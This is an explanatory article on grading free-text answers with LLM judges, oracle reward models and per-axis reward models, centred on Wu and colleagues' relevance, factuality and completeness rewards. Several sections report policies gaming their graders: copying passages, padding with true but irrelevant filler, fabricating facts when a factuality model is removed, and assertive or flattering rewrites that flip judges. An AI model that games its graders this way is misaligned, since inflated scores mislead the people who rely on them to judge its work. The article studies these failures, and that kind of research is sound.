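# Using LLM judges and oracle reward models to score open-ended answers on relevance, factuality and completeness

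## What graders of free-text answers are and what they score

Language models mostly answer in free text. A program can mark a multiple-choice test by matching letters against a key, but no key lists every good way to explain a court ruling or a drug's side effects. Developers and researchers therefore rely on graders, which assign scores to answers. A grader can be a person, a language model with instructions to judge, or a model trained on human labels to output a number. People are slow and expensive, so automatic graders do much of the grading.

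Take the question "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open, and how tall is it?" A good answer would be "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and now stands 330 metres tall." Compare it with these:

- **Padded:** "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and now stands 330 metres tall. Paris has long drawn visitors from all over Europe, especially during spring."
- **Wrong:** "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and now stands 330 metres tall."
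- **Partial:** "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889."

The padded answer falls short on *relevance*, which requires every part of an answer to bear on the question. The wrong answer falls short on *factuality*, which requires every statement to be true or supported by the supplied evidence. The partial answer falls short on *completeness*, which requires the answer to include everything needed. Graders score these three qualities, called axes, separately. Each of these answers falls short on only one axis, so a single overall score would not show what to fix.

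The division into relevance, factuality and completeness goes back to *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), in which annotators marked errors of each type in model answers. The paper compares relevance to precision (how much of the answer was wanted) and completeness to recall (how much of what was wanted is in the answer). A model can nearly always improve its recall by writing more, but this usually lowers its precision.

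Other researchers define relevance differently, so relevance scores from different projects may not be comparable. Wu and colleagues would count the padded answer's second sentence as a relevance error, a category that also includes repetition and incoherence. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues) treats conciseness as a separate quality, so the same answer could be fully relevant but too long. *LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) includes relevance in a broader "helpfulness" score. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines relevance for summaries much as above, but there was too little labelled data for answers based on retrieved documents, so the paper scores the relevance of the documents instead.

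### Why counting shared words does not work

Before language models could judge text, researchers usually scored an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, an answer known to be good. The best-known measure of this kind is ROUGE, which dates from 2004 and was meant for summaries. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The good answer above has 12 words. With that as the reference, the scores come out like this:

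| Answer | Words | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padded | 24 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| Partial | 6 | 6 | 0.67 |
| "Year: 1889. Height: 330 m." | 5 | 2 | 0.24 |

The false answer gets the highest score because one wrong digit changes only one word out of twelve. The padded and partial answers tie, although they have opposite faults. The answer in the last row is perfectly good but gets the lowest score.

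ROUGE also misgrades answers to real questions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the common practice of calling an answer correct if its score on ROUGE-L, a variant that respects word order, reaches 0.3. Each of the four answers in the table scores the same on ROUGE-L as on ROUGE-1, so this rule would fail only the good one. On a set of real Google queries, one small Mistral model had an accuracy of 7.8% under the 0.3 rule and 39.0% when an LLM judge graded the same answers. The most frequent error was marking down correct but wordy answers, such as a full sentence about Jane Austen where the reference was just "1813". Some wrong answers also scored too high. For example, "23 episodes" can score well against a reference of "24 episodes". BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves, agreed with the LLM judge less than ROUGE did.

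The same researchers asked three people to label 200 answers on which ROUGE and the LLM judge disagreed. Agreement with the human labels was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge, but selecting only disagreements exaggerates the gap. Overlap metrics do much better when answers are short and fixed in form. In *ListQA* (2026), which covers questions whose answers are lists, human graders labelled 3,313 list items. A ROUGE threshold agreed with them on 89.3% of the items and an LLM judge on 92.8%.

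Overlap measures also work poorly on longer answers. Wu and colleagues compared four systems whose ROUGE scores all lay between 48.96 and 49.93 out of 100. A trained grader estimated that the share of sentences without a factual error ranged from 75% to 82% across the systems, and human annotators saw similar differences. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) attributes the wide adoption of LLM judges to this growing mismatch between overlap measures and the long, varied answers of modern models.

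### True, or true to the passages

Factuality can mean truth about the world or agreement with the passages that the model received along with the question, which is usually called faithfulness or groundedness. Suppose the passage is a guidebook page from 2021 that gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 324 metres, which was right until a new antenna raised it to 330 metres in 2022. An answer of 324 metres is faithful to the page but out of date, while an answer of 330 metres is true but unfaithful to the page.

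Many "factuality" graders actually measure faithfulness, which is whether the supplied documents support the answer. Wu and colleagues' annotators checked statements against supplied passages, and Coman and colleagues reject an answer as not factual if the model drew on its own memory instead of the documents. Checking an answer against a passage is much easier than checking it without one, and users of a legal or medical search tool may specifically want what the documents contain. But a high faithfulness score doesn't show that an answer is true, because the documents may be wrong.

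### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. The prompt contains the question, the answer, the criteria and a scale, and sometimes a reference answer or source passages. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang et al., 2026) describes the usual form, in which the judge writes a critique and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. Developers can change what the judge scores just by editing the prompt.

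A reward model is trained on human or machine labels to output a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard construction, in which developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. The model no longer writes text, so scoring is quick, but the score comes without an explanation, and changing the criteria means collecting new labels and retraining. A generative reward model is a hybrid that is trained on preference data but writes its verdict as text.

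Neither LLM judges nor reward models are better on every task. On research-level mathematics, Son and colleagues found that the best LLM judge ranked a correct solution first 72% of the time, against 37% for the best conventional reward model. Coman and colleagues found the reverse on a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. Their own reward model, trained on only 4,000 pairs of answers, picked the better answer in 75% of cases, while OpenAI's much larger o1, prompted as a judge, scored 55%. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the benchmark gave o1 credit only if it chose the right answer in both orders of presentation. Guessing would therefore earn o1 25%, but would earn 50% for the reward model, which scores each answer alone.

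### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A grader can work *pointwise*, giving each answer a score on its own, or *pairwise*, choosing the better of two answers. Zhang and colleagues' judge works pointwise, with a score from 0 to 10 on each of four qualities, which they then average. (Averages need watching: scores of 10, 10, 10 and 2 come to a respectable 8, even if the 2 is for faithfulness.)

Pairwise comparison reveals small differences that a coarse scale would miss, and the grader doesn't have to decide what a 7 means. But it requires many comparisons, since ten answers make 45 pairs, and the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It can also be easier to sway with style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer of a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the judge's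 preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only about 9% of the time with pointwise scores. The judges were four open-weight models that are now old, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones. Pointwise preferences may also have flipped less partly because the scores miss small differences. When the study compared answers of equal quality, pointwise scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, which is correct there but would be a drawback if one answer were slightly better.

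Most reward models combine the two approaches. They learn from pairs and then score answers one at a time. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

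Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed human choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose people preferred the good Eiffel Tower answer to the wrong one, and the reward model gives them 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model's predicted probability of that preference is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The slope of the loss is steeper when the order is wrong, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks incorrectly.

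Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a reward has no natural zero. Each training pair consists of two answers to the same question, so the loss does not determine how scores compare across questions. A reward of 2.0 on one question and 1.0 on another does not show that the first question got the better answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The book also points out that the choice of pairs limits what the model can learn. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn to score format and tone and never learn to distinguish 1889 from 1899.

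### What "oracle" means

In theory, an oracle is a perfect grader. Son and colleagues define it as a function that returns 1 if a solution is fully correct and 0 otherwise, and note that it is typically unavailable. In experiments, the word means a grader whose scores the researchers treat as the truth. This practice comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive to collect, they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained another reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then used the gold model's scores as the measure of real quality. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the one trained on its labels, to mimic the fact that a reward model can't fully capture human preferences.

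So "oracle" names a role in an experiment. It does not mean that the grader is right. The same reward model could be the oracle in one experiment and the flawed grader under study in the next. If an oracle happens to favour long answers, then within that experiment long answers count as good ones, and no amount of further measurement with the same oracle will reveal the mistake. (The word has one more use in this literature: "oracle passages" are passages supplied because they are known to contain the answer.)

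### How training raises a score

Graders can also supply the signal for reinforcement learning. The model in training, known as the policy, writes answers to a batch of questions, and a grader scores them. An update then makes answers that scored well more probable and answers that scored badly less so, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. Nobody has to show the policy a correct answer. The score it learns to raise is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people actually want, and pushing it too far can make answers worse while the score keeps climbing. A common safeguard is the KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The policy then maximises

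average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. In practice, the penalty is summed over tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the policy now gives it 0.6, writing that token reduces the reward by β × log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.07 points when β is 0.1. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small one lets it change more to increase its reward. The penalty doesn't depend on the quality of the answer, so a change that fixes a habitual error is penalized as much as an equally large one that exploits a weakness in the grader.

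### What graders are for

Comparing models is the least demanding use of a grader. The grader scores many answers from each model, so its random errors largely average out, although a consistent bias in favour of one model's style does not.

A grader needs to be more reliable when it chooses among samples. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the grader picks the best to show to a user or use for training. Lambert describes rejection sampling, in which developers keep the answers that a reward model scores highest and fine-tune the model on them. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per question and trained the model to favour the highest-scoring ones over the lowest-scoring ones. Picking the top-scoring answer also selects for the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader passes one bad answer in a hundred, and its errors are independent. Given a hundred bad answers to a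 hard question, it has about a 63% chance of passing at least one, and it will then select an answer it wrongly passed.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest test of a grader because the policy changes in response to the scores. If the grader gives high scores to some kind of bad answer, training makes that kind more common, so the grader's error rate can be far higher by the end than it was before training.

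## Labelling answers and training a reward model for each axis

Wu and colleagues paid people to mark relevance, factuality and completeness errors in about 3,400 answers, trained a small reward model for each type of error, and then trained a policy on a weighted sum of the three scores. Later projects reuse their labels and reward models, so their design choices, including one or two that reward the wrong thing, still affect published results.

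### What the annotators marked

The questions come from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that have more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two correct answers because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that July. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the needed information, so the policy has to read and summarise them but doesn't need to search. The resulting dataset, QA-Feedback, has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

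Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a language model that is tiny by current standards, on 1,000 human-written answers. It then answered the remaining training questions and the development questions. Fifteen workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chosen from about 70 submissions to a qualifying test, marked the errors in one answer per question:

| Axis | What workers marked | Unit | Agreement between two workers |
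| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% |
| Factuality | Text that the passages contradict or do not support | Sentence | 92% |
| Completeness | Missing information that the passages contain | Whole answer | 85% |

A sub-sentence is the text between commas or semicolons. In the prime minister example, one answer stated that Meighen was in office "from 1920 to 1926", which is a factual error because he was out of office for most of that time. Another added that he led the Conservative Party until 1926 and again in the 1940s, which is true but irrelevant.

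The agreement figures come from 300 answers that two workers marked independently. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they usually agreed on whether a sub-sentence or sentence contained one, and this decided the units. (Raw agreement flatters the labels somewhat. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.)

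Workers did not fact-check text they had marked as irrelevant. Each span could carry only one label, and irrelevance came first on the list, so an off-topic sentence with a wrong date would count as irrelevant, not false. Of the marked spans, 76% were relevance errors and 24% were factual errors, but the 24% excludes any false statements inside irrelevant text.

The relevance labels also depend on a reference answer. Workers saw a human-written answer to each question, and background information counted as relevant only if that answer used it. Direct answers counted as relevant whenever the passages supported them. This kept the labels consistent with ASQA, but some background was labelled irrelevant only because one writer had not used it.

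After marking the errors, workers rewrote the answer to fix them. Marking and rewriting together took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, whereas writing an answer for ASQA took about 15 minutes. For comparison, the same workers also judged pairs of answers on overall quality. Each question had four answers, and judging all six pairs also took about six minutes.

### Three reward models

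All three reward models start from Longformer, a language model that reads long texts but does not generate text. The relevance model receives the question and the answer, with a separator before each sub-sentence. At each separator, it predicts whether the next sub-sentence contains an error. It is trained with the usual classification loss, −log of the probability it assigned to the correct label. Wu and colleagues left the passages out of its input because relevance to the question shouldn't depend on them. They also ignored marked spans of fewer than five words, which mostly reflected workers being too strict. That left 7,379 sub-sentences with an error and 8,059 without.

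The factuality model works the same way, but on whole sentences and with the passages in its input. Its training data included 1,600 sentences with an error and 3,411 without. Nobody had checked the factuality of sentences with only a relevance error, so these had no factuality label and did not contribute to the loss. The model still has to score such sentences when it is used to train a policy, even though it was never trained to score them.

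In policy training, "no error" becomes a reward of +1 and "error" becomes −1. A narrow verdict counts as much as a confident one.

The completeness model gives one number for the whole answer. It learns from pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier, but no person compared the pairs. Wu and colleagues generated them from the workers' rewrites:

1. They matched each sub-sentence of the corrected answer to the passage sentence that shared the most words with it. The matched passage sentences form a set S.
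2. They sampled four new answers from the fine-tuned policy and matched each one to the passages in the same way, which gave a set S′ for each answer.
3. They scored each new answer by the share of S that it covered, |S′ ∩ S| / |S|.
4. They paired the new answers, treated the one with the higher score as preferred, and dropped ties. This produced 6,821 pairs.

Suppose the corrected answer uses passage sentences 2, 3, 5 and 8. A new answer that uses sentences 2, 5 and 9 covers two of the four and scores 0.5. Another that uses 2, 3 and 5 scores 0.75, so it becomes the preferred answer. In a hand check of 50 matches, over 90% were right.

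The formula measures only recall. Sentence 9 doesn't lower the first answer's score, and an answer that copied every passage would get a perfect score of 1. The matching also relies on shared words, so "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" would probably match the passage sentence that gives 1889 and earn credit for covering it. Training a policy on completeness alone would therefore encourage copying and do little to encourage accuracy, so the other two reward models have to counter both problems.

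### How accurate the reward models are

Wu and colleagues measured how often each model agreed with the labels on the development questions. The last column below is an estimate of how often guessing would agree with them. For relevance and factuality, the estimate assumes that the development labels have the same proportions as the training labels and that the guesser always picks the more common label.

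| Reward model | Accuracy | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Factuality | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Completeness (pairs) | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference (pairs) | 57.2% | 50% |

The factuality model has the highest accuracy, but it beats guessing by the smallest margin of the three axis models. All of these figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers also used the development set to choose the best version of each model.

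The overall-preference model, trained on 14,981 human comparisons, reaches 57.2% accuracy, only slightly better than chance. Wu and colleagues take this as support for scoring each axis separately, since people find it hard to compare two long answers that have different faults. Annotators also agreed with each other more on the separate axes than on overall preference. But the gap between this model and the completeness model, which reaches 70.9%, overstates the advantage of separate axes, because the completeness model had an easier target. Its labels came from a formula that always gives the same verdict on the same pair, whereas human preference labels are inconsistent.

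Out of 20 errors by the relevance model, all concerned background information, where the labels also depended most on the reference answer. The model rarely marked a direct answer as irrelevant. The factuality model caught more than 80% of the factual errors in direct answers, where most factual errors occurred, but it often misjudged sentences that paraphrased a passage instead of copying it. If paraphrases are more likely to be penalised than copies, a policy can raise its expected reward by copying.

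### Adding up the rewards

The policy trains on this combined reward:

0.3 × (sum of relevance rewards) + 0.5 × (sum of factuality rewards) + 0.3 × completeness score − KL penalty

The policy receives each relevance or factuality reward at the end of the text being scored, and the completeness reward at the end of the answer. The training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), can then link a penalty to the sentence that caused it. In ordinary preference training, the policy receives one score for the whole answer after the last token. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of timing separately, on a task that required avoiding toxic language. Using the same toxicity grader, scoring after every sentence reduced average worst-case toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a single score at the end.

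The Eiffel Tower question from the previous section shows how the sums work. Assume that the passages support everything except the date 1899, and that the reward models make no mistakes:

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and now stands 330 metres tall. | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and now stands 330 metres tall. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
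| Paris has long drawn visitors from all over Europe. | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Paris has long drawn visitors from all over Europe, especially during spring. | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

If the good answer in the first row has a completeness score of 1.0, its total is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, before the KL penalty. Adding the irrelevant sentence in the third row raises the total to 1.3, even though every grader worked perfectly. The version in the fourth row lowers the total only because its comma creates a second irrelevant sub-sentence.

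In general, a true but irrelevant sentence with one clause scores the factuality weight minus the relevance weight, which is positive whenever the factuality weight is larger. Under the annotation rule, irrelevance took priority and the truth of irrelevant text did not count, but the combined reward still gives credit for it. One fix would be to reward factuality only in text that passes the relevance check, which would give the third sentence a score of −0.3.

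The rewards are also sums, not averages, so each additional true and relevant sentence adds at least 0.8, which favours longer answers.

The KL penalty limits this. With β at 0.3 in this experiment, doubling a single token's probability added a penalty of about 0.21, roughly the reward for a sentence of filler. But the starting model already wrote plenty of filler, and keeping it added no penalty. On the test questions, 51.3% of sub-sentences passed the relevance model both before and after training, while the factuality and completeness scores improved.

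### Relevance against completeness

Wu and colleagues chose the weights by searching for a combination that let all three rewards rise during training. They then changed only the relevance weight. In the results below, relevance and factuality are the shares of text that the reward models passed, and completeness is an average score with no natural zero.

| Relevance weight | A true, irrelevant one-clause sentence earns | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
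| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

A small change in one weight made the answers almost 50% longer. Relevance fell as completeness rose, which is again the trade-off between precision and recall. Factuality also rose, probably because the longer answers took more of their text from the passages, and such text is nearly always faithful to them. The researchers also read 30 sets of answers, and 24 followed this pattern.

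Which row is best depends on the reader. Someone who wants a quick fact may prefer the first setting, and a student reading around a subject may prefer the last. Whoever sets the weights is choosing what counts as a good answer, and that choice can't be derived from the reward models.

The researchers also removed each reward model in turn and trained the policy on the other two. These results are for the development questions, so the numbers for the full system differ slightly from those above:

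| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.1 | 97 |
| All three reward models | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.3 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.5 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.2 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.6 | 94 |

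Without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages. The completeness model rewarded this, and its score rose from 0.266 to 0.742, because the copied text included what the question needed along with everything else. That score alone would have made the copying look like a large improvement. ROUGE, which was not used in training, reflected the failure despite its faults as a metric. It fell from 44.3 to 38.5 because the answers no longer resembled the human-written ones.

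Removing the factuality model had nearly the opposite effect. The policy answered directly, but it ignored the passages and made things up. One question asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012. The passages give only the disaster's total cost, about $2 billion, including compensation, towing and scrapping. The policy trained without the factuality model gave a short, on-topic answer that wrongly put the cost of raising the ship at about $2 billion. The policy trained without the relevance model described the salvage at length and gave the $2 billion total twice.

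The competition is also visible during normal training with all three models. The relevance reward rose for the first 250 steps and then declined, completeness fell and then recovered, and factuality rose throughout.

### Whether people preferred the answers

The scores in both tables come from the reward models used to train the policy, and the researchers kept the version of the policy with the highest reward on the development questions. An increase in these scores shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether the answers improved or the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward models.

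The human evaluation is therefore more informative. The same group of workers compared the three-axis policy's answers to 200 test questions with those of a policy trained on overall preferences. They rated the three-axis answer better on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), and called the other 45% ties. If workers were equally likely to prefer either policy's answer, a gap at least this large would occur more than a quarter of the time, so the evaluation does not establish that people preferred the three-axis answers overall.

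The evidence on individual axes is stronger. On completeness, the three-axis policy beat the preference-trained one in 19.5% of cases and lost in 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors. The preference-trained policy made fewer factual errors than the starting model but wrote more irrelevant and repetitive text. The three-axis policy was also more factual and more complete than a model fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions, even though those answers cost much more to collect.

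The comparison can't show why the method worked, because the two policies differed in the kind of labels, the number of reward models and how often rewards arrived. Any of these could explain the difference in results. The workers who judged the answers had also supplied the labels, so they may have favoured the standards they had already learned to apply.

### Reusing the reward models for several objectives

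With this approach, each choice of weights requires another run of reinforcement learning. Multi-objective methods aim to produce a range of policies more cheaply. One of them is MODPO, short for multi-objective direct preference optimization, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no reinforcement learning. MODPO adds the score from an axis reward model to the loss:

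loss = −log σ( (β × Δ − (1 − w) × Δr) / w )

Here Δ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability during training minus the change in the rejected answer's. Δr is the preferred answer's axis reward minus the rejected answer's. Overall human preference has weight w, and the axis has weight 1 − w.

Suppose that β is 0.5, w is 0.4 and Δ is zero, as it is at the start of training. If people preferred an answer whose relevance reward is 1 point lower than the other's, the term inside σ is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. If the preferred answer's reward is 1 point higher, the term is −1.5 and the loss is 1.70. The gradient with respect to Δ is about four and a half times as large for the second pair. The policy therefore learns most from pairs on which people and the axis model agree, and a smaller w strengthens the axis model's influence.

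Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on the preference pairs in QA-Feedback. They used the three reward models that Wu and colleagues released for the axis rewards. MODPO took 9.4 GPU hours per policy, compared with 34.0 for reinforcement learning, and scored higher at a similar distance from the starting model.

The same reward models also served as the evaluators. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they wanted to avoid the cost of evaluation with GPT models. They even left one method out of their main comparison for this reason. That method was best-of-n sampling, which keeps the top-scoring of n answers, so evaluating it with the same reward models makes it, in their words, "an unfair oracle". But MODPO and its reinforcement-learning rival also trained on those scores, so the objection applies to them too, if less strongly. The comparison can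 show which method raises the scores more efficiently. It can't show that either one improves the answers. (In the paper's experiments on safety, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as separate evaluators.)

The reward models also may not generalise to answers from other models, because they were trained on T5-large's errors and other models make different ones. For this reason, Wu and colleagues chose not to use them on ChatGPT's answers and read those by hand instead. Applying the reward models to LLaMA-7B carries the same risk.

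Zhou and colleagues also found that some policies learned to copy the passages when factuality or completeness had a large weight. They point out that copying alone can satisfy both axes, so the two may amount to a single objective. For this reason, they replaced completeness with overall preference in one of their experiments with three objectives.

Model merging takes even less computation. A developer trains a few specialised policies once, then averages their parameters in whatever proportions a user wants. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the specialists also benefit from mixed rewards. A policy trained mainly on factuality, with some weight on the other axes, scored higher on factuality than one trained on factuality alone, and it drifted more slowly from the starting model. They attribute this to the errors of one reward model partly cancelling those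 of another. This seems plausible, but they too measure success by a weighted sum of the training rewards.

An evaluator can also be less independent than its description suggests. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 policies on QA-Feedback with reward models of varying accuracy, then scored the results with three "independent" reward models. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies, not the most accurate ones. But the evaluators' accuracies (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) exactly match those of the original reward models from 2023, so they are almost certainly the same models. They share their training labels and architecture with the reward models under test.

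That overlap should, if anything, have favoured the most accurate reward models, which resemble the evaluators most closely, so the result is more surprising. But chance could explain some of it. Many reward models are moderately accurate and only a few are highly accurate, so the luckiest run will probably come from the middle. The safer conclusion is that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy.

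### What later work has changed

Some developers still train a small reward model for each quality. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for comments on fiction, using human ratings of qualities such as how specific or actionable a comment is. The trained models' scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings of overall constructiveness, compared with 0.38 for a group of LLM judges. The advantage is small, and the trained models had learned from ratings in the same collection.

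For factuality, newer methods mostly replace hand-marked errors with automatic checks. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a program that splits an answer into claims, single checkable statements, and looks for evidence for each one. If F of the T claims have support, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a baseline answer, otherwise 0)

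The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to cover relevance and general quality. New topics need no human labels, and a false claim now lowers the average for the whole answer. But the detail term is a weak substitute for completeness, because it counts supported claims whether or not the question calls for them.

Adding true but irrelevant claims can still increase an answer's reward. If eight of an answer's ten claims are supported, its first term is 8/11, or 0.73. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises this to 13/16, or 0.81, and the detail term also rises. The only possible penalty is the fixed amount μ, which applies if the judge changes its verdict. Once the answer has lost that comparison, more padding adds no further penalty.

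Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, confirmed that this reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which they call filler. When they retrained a model with it, 36% of the model's biographies contained filler. This doesn't prove that the reward caused the filler, since 36% is at the low end of the range for the tested methods that wrote long answers. But their run was only a tenth as long as the original, which may have been too short for the policy to exploit the weakness.

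Their wider comparison tested five methods of training for factuality on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None substantially improved on the untrained model. Only two gains were statistically significant. One came from a policy that had collapsed into one-sentence answers, and the other was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training budgets were smaller than in the original papers, so longer training might still produce gains. Counting only relevant claims lowered the precision of long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. These drops are upper limits, because the relevance filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

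A blunter way to discourage padding is to penalise length. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factuality reward with a penalty for excessive length and a score from a general preference model. The length penalty is easy to compute and needs no relevance labels, but it also penalises long answers to questions that need them. Amatya and colleagues suggest that future rewards should credit only claims that are both supported and relevant, so the sentence about visitors to Paris would earn no credit even though it is true.

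## Prompting a language model to score an answer

Training a reward model for each axis takes thousands of labelled answers, but an LLM judge can score the same axes from a written description without any labels. The judge's scores depend heavily on how the prompt defines the task and what material the prompt includes, and some common defaults are poor choices.

### One overall score or one call per axis

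Many prompts ask for a single verdict on several qualities at once. A typical one in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not to let length influence its decision. The prompt gives no weights, so it is unclear how much a wrong date counts against a thorough explanation. Rewarding detail while ignoring length is also hard to do consistently.

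A prompt can instead ask for several scores in one reply, but then the scores tend to influence each other. Psychologists call this the halo effect. For example, a teacher who likes an essay's argument may also mark its grammar too generously. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the effect on Brazilian school essays, which have five separate marks. It calculated the correlation between a judge's five marks after removing what the essay's quality and the judge's general strictness would explain. Scoring each quality in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Five of the six judges improved, though all six were cheap models and this test was not part of the study's original plan.

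Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that using a separate call for each criterion multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost far less. They reached the same conclusions about accuracy with separate calls as with a single combined call, so the main benefit of separate calls is probably cleaner scores on each axis.

Each axis also needs a precise definition. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed criteria made scores much more consistent across differently worded prompts.

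Completeness is the easiest of the three criteria to word badly, because long answers look complete. A prompt like "How thorough is this answer?" is likely to reward padding. A better prompt tells the judge to list what the question requires, check the answer for each item, and give no credit for anything else. Rubrics formalize this approach, but judges can be too generous with partial credit even with a rubric. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 72B a reference answer and grading guidelines for school science questions, and it still often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct.

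### Which scale to use

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six LLM judges to score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks. The researchers compared the average human score with the average LLM score using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which rewards matching numbers as well as matching rankings. For two sets of scores on n items, it is

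ICC = (I − E) / (I + E + (2/n) × (R − E))

Here I measures the variation between items, R the variation between the two raters' averages, and E the remaining variation. Suppose people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1. But I is 3.33, R is 2 and E is 0, so the ICC is 3.33/4.33, or 0.77. The ICC is lower because the judge scores every answer one point higher than people do.

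Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale:

| Benchmark | What the raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
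| MT-Bench | Open-ended answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

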